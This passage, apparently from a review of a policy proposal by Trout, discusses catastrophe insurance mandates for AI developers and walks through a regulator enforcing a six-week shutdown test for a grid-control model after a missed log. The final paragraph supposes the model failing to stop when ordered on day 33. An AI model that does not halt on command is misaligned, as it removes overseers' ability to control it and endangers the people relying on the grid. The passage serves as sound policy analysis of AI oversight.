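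Trout expects insurers to help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders, because companies that injure their own customers already lose sales. An insurer that covers several developers might also have more reason than any one of them to pay for safety research, because the insurer would benefit whichever company used the results.

Trout does not think such insurance will develop unaided, and proposes a mandate that covers only catastrophes. The mandate would encourage the formation of one specialized insurer for the few largest developers, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. It would ban pure captives, which are insurers that a company owns to cover its own risks, presumably because a captive has little reason to be strict with its owner. Trout considers a broad mandate that allows shallow cover worse.

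Critics such as the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that insurers usually make good regulators. Trout reports their examples of insurers that failed to control moral hazard, failed to coordinate with one another, or charged too little in order to win customers. A single insurer would at least have no rivals to undercut, but a mutual would belong to the developers it was supposed to discipline. Each developer would want the others to be careful, since they would share the losses. But none would want a requirement that delayed its own launch, so they might agree on requirements that delayed nobody.

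The mutual would also need time to collect enough money. If five developers each paid $400 million a year, it would take ten years to collect $20 billion. If a blackout happened at the end of the second year, the mutual would have only $4 billion, and other insurers or the government would have to cover the rest. If the government charged little for this coverage, taxpayers would again bear much of the risk that the mandate was meant to place on the companies.

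An insurer doesn't know about hazards that nobody knows about either, but it can charge more for a model with a short record or no independent cut-off, much as car insurers charge new drivers more without predicting how they will crash. The insurer also loses its own money if it is wrong, so it has a better reason to investigate than a certifier who collects a fee either way. But it has no reason to care about losses above the $20 billion limit, and the grid blackout would do $100 billion of damage. Trout considers the objection that insurance might crowd out regulation that applies before an accident. For the largest catastrophes, insurance would be a poor substitute for that regulation.

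### A missed test

All these measures need sanctions. Without a penalty for refusing, a company can turn away inspectors, ignore an investigator's questions, let its insurance lapse or release a model without permission. The White House accord has no such penalty. With one, a regulator can punish a missed step months before any harm occurs.

Suppose the law requires the grid developer to repeat the six-week stop test after every major update and send the regulator the log each night. The developer updates its model on September 1 and starts the test the same day. On September 20, no log arrives, though no grid has had any trouble.

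The regulator immediately orders the developer to restart the model on every grid at least once every two weeks, because nobody has tested the new version for longer than 19 days. The order keeps the power on and works even if nobody suspects a fault. It also makes starting with persuasion safer, as Ayres and Braithwaite recommend.

An official then calls to ask what happened. If the test crashed and two teams each thought the other had restarted it, the regulator tells the developer to put one manager in charge and sends an auditor to check. If the developer argues that a faster simulation would be just as informative, the regulator examines the evidence and may change the rule, but the two-week limit stays in force until it decides.

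If the managers instead admit that they moved the computers to their next model to launch it before a rival's, the regulator gives them five days to restart the test and warns them of a $3 million fine for each day after that. Finishing the test would cost them about $102 million, mostly from delaying the next model. That is roughly $2.4 million a day over six weeks, so complying would cost less than the fines. If they still refuse after two weeks of fines, the regulator blocks the release of the next model, which removes the reason for skipping the test. As a last step, it suspends the updated version and returns the grids to the previous one, which passed. If somebody had faked the log, it would also refer the case to prosecutors.

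Most companies would presumably restart the test within the five days. If the model then did not stop when ordered to on day 33, the developer would have to repair it, and the regulator would have to warn every other company whose models run for weeks at a time.
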